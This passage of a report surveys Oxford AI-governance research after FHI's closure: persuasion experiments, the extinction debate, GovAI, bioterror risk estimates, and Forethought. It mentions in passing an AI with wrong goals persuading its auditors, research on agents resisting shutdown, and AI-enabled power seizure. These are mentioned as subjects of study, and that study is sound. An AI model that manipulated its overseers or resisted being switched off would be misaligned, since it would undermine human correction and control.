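The project's 42 researchers included staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), the government body that tests frontier models. The Cosmos Institute, which pays for Koralus's lab, also supported Kearns, the review's second author.

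### The Oxford Internet Institute: political persuasion

AISI was more deeply involved in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), a set of experiments on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg, a lead author, and Christopher Summerfield, a senior one, are affiliated with both Oxford and AISI. In the experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

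Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. In these experiments, tailoring made very little difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model about the user | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open-source models) | 2.3 |
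| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

Packing the conversation with checkable claims persuaded people most, but the models became less accurate as they did it. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial persuasive effect remained a month later.

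Choosing among candidate replies raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. AIGI's researchers have proposed that governments monitor cloud companies for huge training runs, but this would not detect such a model, which someone could run on a laptop.

The participants were paid to take a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would choose to sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. The team's next paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this doubt. It matched models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made a model write at human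 speed and length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers. This is better evidence of an effect on behaviour, although the conversations still took place in a text-based experiment.

### Extinction or present harms?

Mittelstadt and his OII colleague Sandra Wachter have long objected to the attention given to human extinction in AI debates. After Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, publicly warned about AI's dangers in 2023, they responded in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that people should "recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on the problems of today. That October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the UK would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet understand. Mittelstadt replied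 in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that researchers had already done an enormous amount to map AI's social and ethical risks, so in his view uncertainty about the future does not justify leaving today's systems unregulated.

The extinction debate reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a public panic around a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Many people were learning for the first time that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

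A month later, in October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *AI's existential crisis* that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risk. Wachter had made a related point in July, listed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How much is AI hacking your emotions?*, that the public is effectively a shareholder in AI companies and should get socially beneficial technology in return. The October argument doesn't depend on whether the companies are right about extinction, because economic growth would be poor compensation if they are, and the public can still ask what it gets for its money if they aren't.

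Bostrom and Ord have both pointed out that humanity can't learn to prevent extinction by trial and error. This gives researchers who put existential risk first a good reply to the older argument that governments should concentrate on present harms. When a company's hiring software discriminates, researchers can measure the damage and courts or legislators can respond, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction. A government that acts only on measured harms would therefore do nothing to prevent the worst outcome. According to Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, Osborne, who co-directs AIGI, and Michael Cohen, another Oxford researcher, were among those who warned MPs that AI could "kill everyone".

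This reply shows why governments can't wait for proof, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is. The percentages in the public debate are personal judgements that vary too much to settle how a government should divide its attention. The reply also gives no reason to delay rules on discrimination or privacy. Mittelstadt's complaint to Sunak was about delay, so someone who fears extinction could fully agree with it.

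The two sides also need some of the same research. If the definitions behind safety benchmarks are as poor as Bean and colleagues found, a good score is weak evidence that a model is safe, whether the worry is discrimination or loss of control. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) also called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. The persuasion research connects the two concerns more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could win over the people who audit it.

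### A master's degree in governing AI

In October 2026 Oxford announced a one-year MSc in Law, Governance and AI. The Faculty of Law and the Department of Politics and International Relations will run it. Its directors are Rebecca Williams, a professor of public and criminal law, and Ben Ansell, a political scientist who studies democratic institutions.

The Oxford Faculty of Law's MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence has three main parts. Students first study how AI affects law and politics, and how different countries regulate it. They then learn enough about machine learning and language models to work with technical teams and begin building applications. In the third part, mixed teams choose a real problem, such as access to justice, and develop an AI or computational response to it. Students also take options in law or politics. Applicants don't need a law degree.

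The course description emphasises accountability, fairness and democratic oversight, and does not mention existential risk. Richard Susskind, technology adviser to the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, chairs the advisory board. A member of Google DeepMind's policy staff also sits on the board. The first students should arrive in the 2027–28 academic year. Those from the UK will pay £34,850 and those from overseas £52,630.

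## Where FHI's people and offshoots went

FHI's AI governance team left in 2021 with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which kept its office in Oxford until April 2025. FHI's later closure affected a smaller and more varied group of researchers. One of FHI's closest neighbours in the university has since closed too, and a new organisation in the city now works on some of the same questions.

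### How GovAI left FHI, its sponsor and Oxford

GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme that started at FHI in 2017. Dafoe founded the centre in 2018. GovAI left the university gradually. When it relaunched as a non-profit, its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI and headed FHI's AI governance team. Dafoe had gone to DeepMind but stayed on as GovAI's president, and the new organisation worked in the same building as FHI. GovAI planned to keep its research largely unchanged and expected the "greater flexibility" of a non-profit to let it do more to bring people into the field.

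GovAI still needed someone to handle its money and contracts. The Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to do this temporarily, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship. The sponsorship lasted until 2024, when GovAI separated from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre and several related projects. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI set up a US charity with a British subsidiary and more than doubled its operations team, partly to take over work Effective Ventures had been doing. GovAI's advisory board became a board of directors, and Dafoe left it. Three of the five directors at the end of 2025 had worked at FHI: Toby Ord, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

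In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office to King's Cross in London. It had said beforehand that London would offer a larger pool of talent, closer contact with policymakers, and stronger connections to other civil society organisations. None of these reasons was a complaint about Oxford, and GovAI had been free of the university's rules for more than three years. The move helped raise GovAI's spending on facilities and equipment from roughly $0.6 million in 2024, about 10% of its total spending, to $2.4 million in 2025, about 20% of a total that had nearly doubled. The 2025 figure includes the one-off cost of fitting out the new office.

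The new office has attracted the visitors GovAI wanted. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, spoke there in November 2025. Leung had been a GovAI affiliate when it relaunched. Some visitors might have come to Oxford too, but an evening event is easier to attend when it is a short journey from Westminster.

GovAI grew quickly, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the previous year's report. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024.

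| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Fellowship applications | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows | 36 | 74 or 81 |

GovAI counts 74 fellows for 2025 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. That chapter also reports a 125% increase over 2024, which matches the total of 81.

GovAI has 40 staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak. But FHI gave its young research scholars two years, while most people who pass through GovAI stay for three months. They do a supervised project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. Another 15 held one-year posts as research scholars in 2025, and that October GovAI ran its first fellowship in Washington, DC.

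About 60% of former GovAI fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. In an earlier survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by half. These figures probably overstate the programme's effect. GovAI accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and many people able to pass that selection would have found work in the field anyway.

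GovAI's research is also more tied to current policy than most of FHI's was. According to one 2025 report, building data centres in the United Arab Emirates would cost American companies about the same in total as building them at home. In a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, researchers measured productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair for the EU code of practice, as was AIGI's Marta Ziosi.

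GovAI still depends on FHI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which helped fund its relaunch and, renamed Coefficient Giving, was still a funder in 2025. In its 2024 report, GovAI acknowledged that it relied on relatively few donors and said it planned to hire a fundraiser to find more.

### From test scores to risk estimates

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, but the scores don't measure how much more likely an attack has become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that increase from the test results. It covers only epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group, not attacks by states.

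Righetti divides the scenario into stages: how many people could carry out an attack, what share of them would try, how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic, and how many people might die. The estimates for each stage come from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Multiplying the first three gives the chance of an epidemic in a given year. Because every estimate is uncertain, Righetti runs the calculation many times with different plausible values to get a range as well as a central figure.

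A test result mainly affects the first stage. If a controlled trial showed that an AI system enabled many more people to do the technical work, Righetti would increase that number and recalculate. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows the yearly probability of such an epidemic before and after AI systems pass the study's thresholds for help with laboratory work and planning, assuming no new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

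| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers (median) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

If the yearly risk stayed at 0.15%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 1.5%. At 1.0% it would be nearly 10%.

The ranges are so wide that they overlap, and Righetti's upper figure for the "before" case is higher than the central figure for the "after" case. The relative increase is probably more reliable than either probability. For example, the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic is the same in both of Righetti's cases, so an error there would change both results by the same proportion. Righetti's central estimates imply an almost sevenfold rise in risk, and the reviewers' imply a sixfold rise, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis, which may have pulled their estimates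 towards Righetti's.

The policy conclusion is more fragile. Righetti calculates that the increase amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss valued at about $100 billion, which would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' central figures imply about 6,000 more deaths and half the loss. A company could therefore accept the method and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold for severe harm. The method still improves on arguing about the test score alone, because the company would have to say which stage it estimated differently.

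The thresholds may be close. In a related 2025 survey that Righetti co-wrote, experts and forecasters estimated how growing AI capabilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. GovAI reports that models had already reached capability levels the experts did not expect until after 2030.

### FHI's last researchers

Because of the hiring freeze, few people were left at FHI to look for new jobs when it closed in April 2024. Owen Cotton-Barratt had resigned in 2021 and Jan Kulveit had left in 2023. Ough describes what several senior researchers were doing by November 2024, and others have since updated their own pages.

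| Person | After FHI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Macrostrategy Research Initiative, with an Oxford postal address | The long-term future |
| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm | The long-term future and rare, severe risks |
| Stuart Armstrong | Co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up | Building safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | Continued his own research | AI governance and strategy |
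| Toby Ord | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | AI governance |

Only Drexler and Ord were working mainly on AI governance, since FHI's specialists in the subject had left with GovAI. The others mostly continued the work they had done at FHI.

Bostrom describes himself as the founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions could affect humanity's long-term future. The company dates from August 2023, the month Oxford's inquiry into him ended and eight months before FHI closed. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what life would be like if the development of superintelligent AI went well. It may be his last book, because he thinks shorter projects make more sense when very capable AI could arrive soon.

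*Neurotech*, a podcast interview by unNatural Selection, introduces Sandberg as a researcher at the Mimir Center, part of Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies. His staff page, *Anders Sandberg*, lists much the same interests as he had in Oxford, including technologies that could change the human condition and how risk models mislead people. When Ough wrote, Sandberg was close to publishing *Grand Futures*, a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve.

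Lewis Hammond, who learned of the closure from the IT worker, was the first author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Its 44 authors included Alan Chan of GovAI and Chandler Smith, who started a doctorate with AIGI later that year. Cotton-Barratt kept publishing philosophy papers after he resigned, including one in 2023 with Hilary Greaves on how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right.

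FHI had been losing technical researchers to AI companies for much longer. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He then led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

Some of those who left came back as visitors. In 2024, Dafoe was both Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). Ding, by then a professor in Washington, gave a public talk at AIGI that year. Robert Trager, who led a research team at GovAI when it became independent, now co-directs AIGI. These links keep university researchers in touch with people who make decisions at AI companies. They also mean that AIGI, which proposes rules for frontier developers, has a fellow who is a senior employee at one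 of those companies.

### The Global Priorities Institute closes

The Global Priorities Institute, the faculty's other young institute with a big-picture agenda, closed at the end of July 2025, little more than 15 months after FHI.

The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It published in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, ran 20 academic workshops and sent young economists to doctoral programmes at Stanford and MIT. Open Philanthropy supported it too, with two grants worth £2,395,000 on top of earlier funding. Greaves was its first director, and the economist Eva Vivalt later took over.

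The institute has given no reason for closing, whereas FHI blamed the faculty in its closing statement, so it's unclear whether the two closed for similar reasons. The institute's record is no longer evidence that conventional academic work was enough to secure a lasting place in Oxford, only that such work could continue there for seven years.

AI had become a substantial part of the institute's research. Elliott Thornley wrote several papers on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI agent that won't resist being switched off. David Thorstad argued against the hypothesis that AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate. Others studied whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Greaves worked with GovAI researchers on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which starts from the premise that controlling who develops a dangerous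 capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it. Society then needs other ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For election interference, for example, this would mean preparing for convincing fake material as well as trying to stop people from making it.

### Forethought

William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Global Priorities Institute, gave up an associate professorship at Oxford to join Forethought, a small research group in the city. He founded it with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They started in mid-2024, within a few months of FHI's closure, and launched publicly in March 2025. Forethought took over the administrative structure of an older foundation with a similar name.

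Forethought is a non-profit company based in Oxford, according to its *About us* page, and listed 14 staff in November 2026. It names FHI as one of its models. Its founders wanted a small staff, freedom for senior researchers to choose their own subjects, and openness to ideas that sound strange. They also decided to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and not to work directly with policymakers, which GovAI does routinely. Some of the Global Priorities Institute's work has continued at Forethought, since Ord is an affiliate and Thornley wrote a paper with MacAskill on risk-averse AI systems in June 2026.

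Forethought has none of FHI's problems with a host faculty, but at its launch all its funding came from two wealthy donors and was enough to last until about March 2026. It did not name the donors, and a reader of the announcement asked why a group that valued transparency would keep them anonymous.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, set out Forethought's main argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that governments should prepare for much more than the danger of losing control of it.

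The argument starts with human research effort, which grows by roughly 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and that efficiency improvements let the same hardware do about ten times as much each year. Together these multiply AI's potential research effort by about 25 each year.

If AI systems one day contributed as much to research as all human researchers do, and each group's contribution counted as one unit, the total would be two. A year later, on these trends, humans would contribute 1.04 units and AI 25, making the total about 13 times as large.

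Thirteen times as much research effort would produce fewer than thirteen times as many discoveries, because much research depends on experiments. If a tenth of the time needed for a discovery is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up, even unlimited thinking can make it only ten times faster, or five times if experiments take a fifth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics or computer science. The estimate of a century's progress in a decade therefore depends on how much of that progress could come from reasoning and simulation, and on whether the growth trends last until AI matches human researchers.

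The case for preparing doesn't depend on the full tenfold acceleration, because the problem is that decisions would arrive much faster while people and institutions would still take about as long to deliberate as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted about 31 hours if history had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

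MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some of these problems can be left for better AI to solve, but that others will arrive before AI that is both capable enough and trustworthy. Some solutions also have to come early. Companies and countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will have the most capable AI, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree. The same reasoning applies to rules on who may claim resources in space, and to the legal status of AI systems that might have interests of their own. These subjects are far from anything in the EU's code of practice, and they are the clearest continuation of FHI's style of work in Oxford.

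Forethought says on its fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, that it produced more than 20 papers in its first year. One of them examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought also says that it advises staff at frontier AI companies and that its research was a main influence on how 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, ranks the world's problems. Extreme concentration of power is now second on that list. The ranking is modest evidence of Forethought's influence, since MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours.

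### The Oxford China Policy Lab

The Oxford China Policy Lab has a looser connection to FHI. Kayla Blomquist, a former US diplomat in China who held a fellowship at GovAI, founded it with Scott Singer, a doctoral student in international relations and an AIGI affiliate. Its researchers study how to reduce global risks from US-China competition, particularly over AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) records a $252,000 grant for general support.

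The lab works more directly with officials than Forethought does. Sam Hogg, the lab's head of policy engagement, reports in *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more* that its staff briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in several countries over a year. Hogg and Blomquist also gave written evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.
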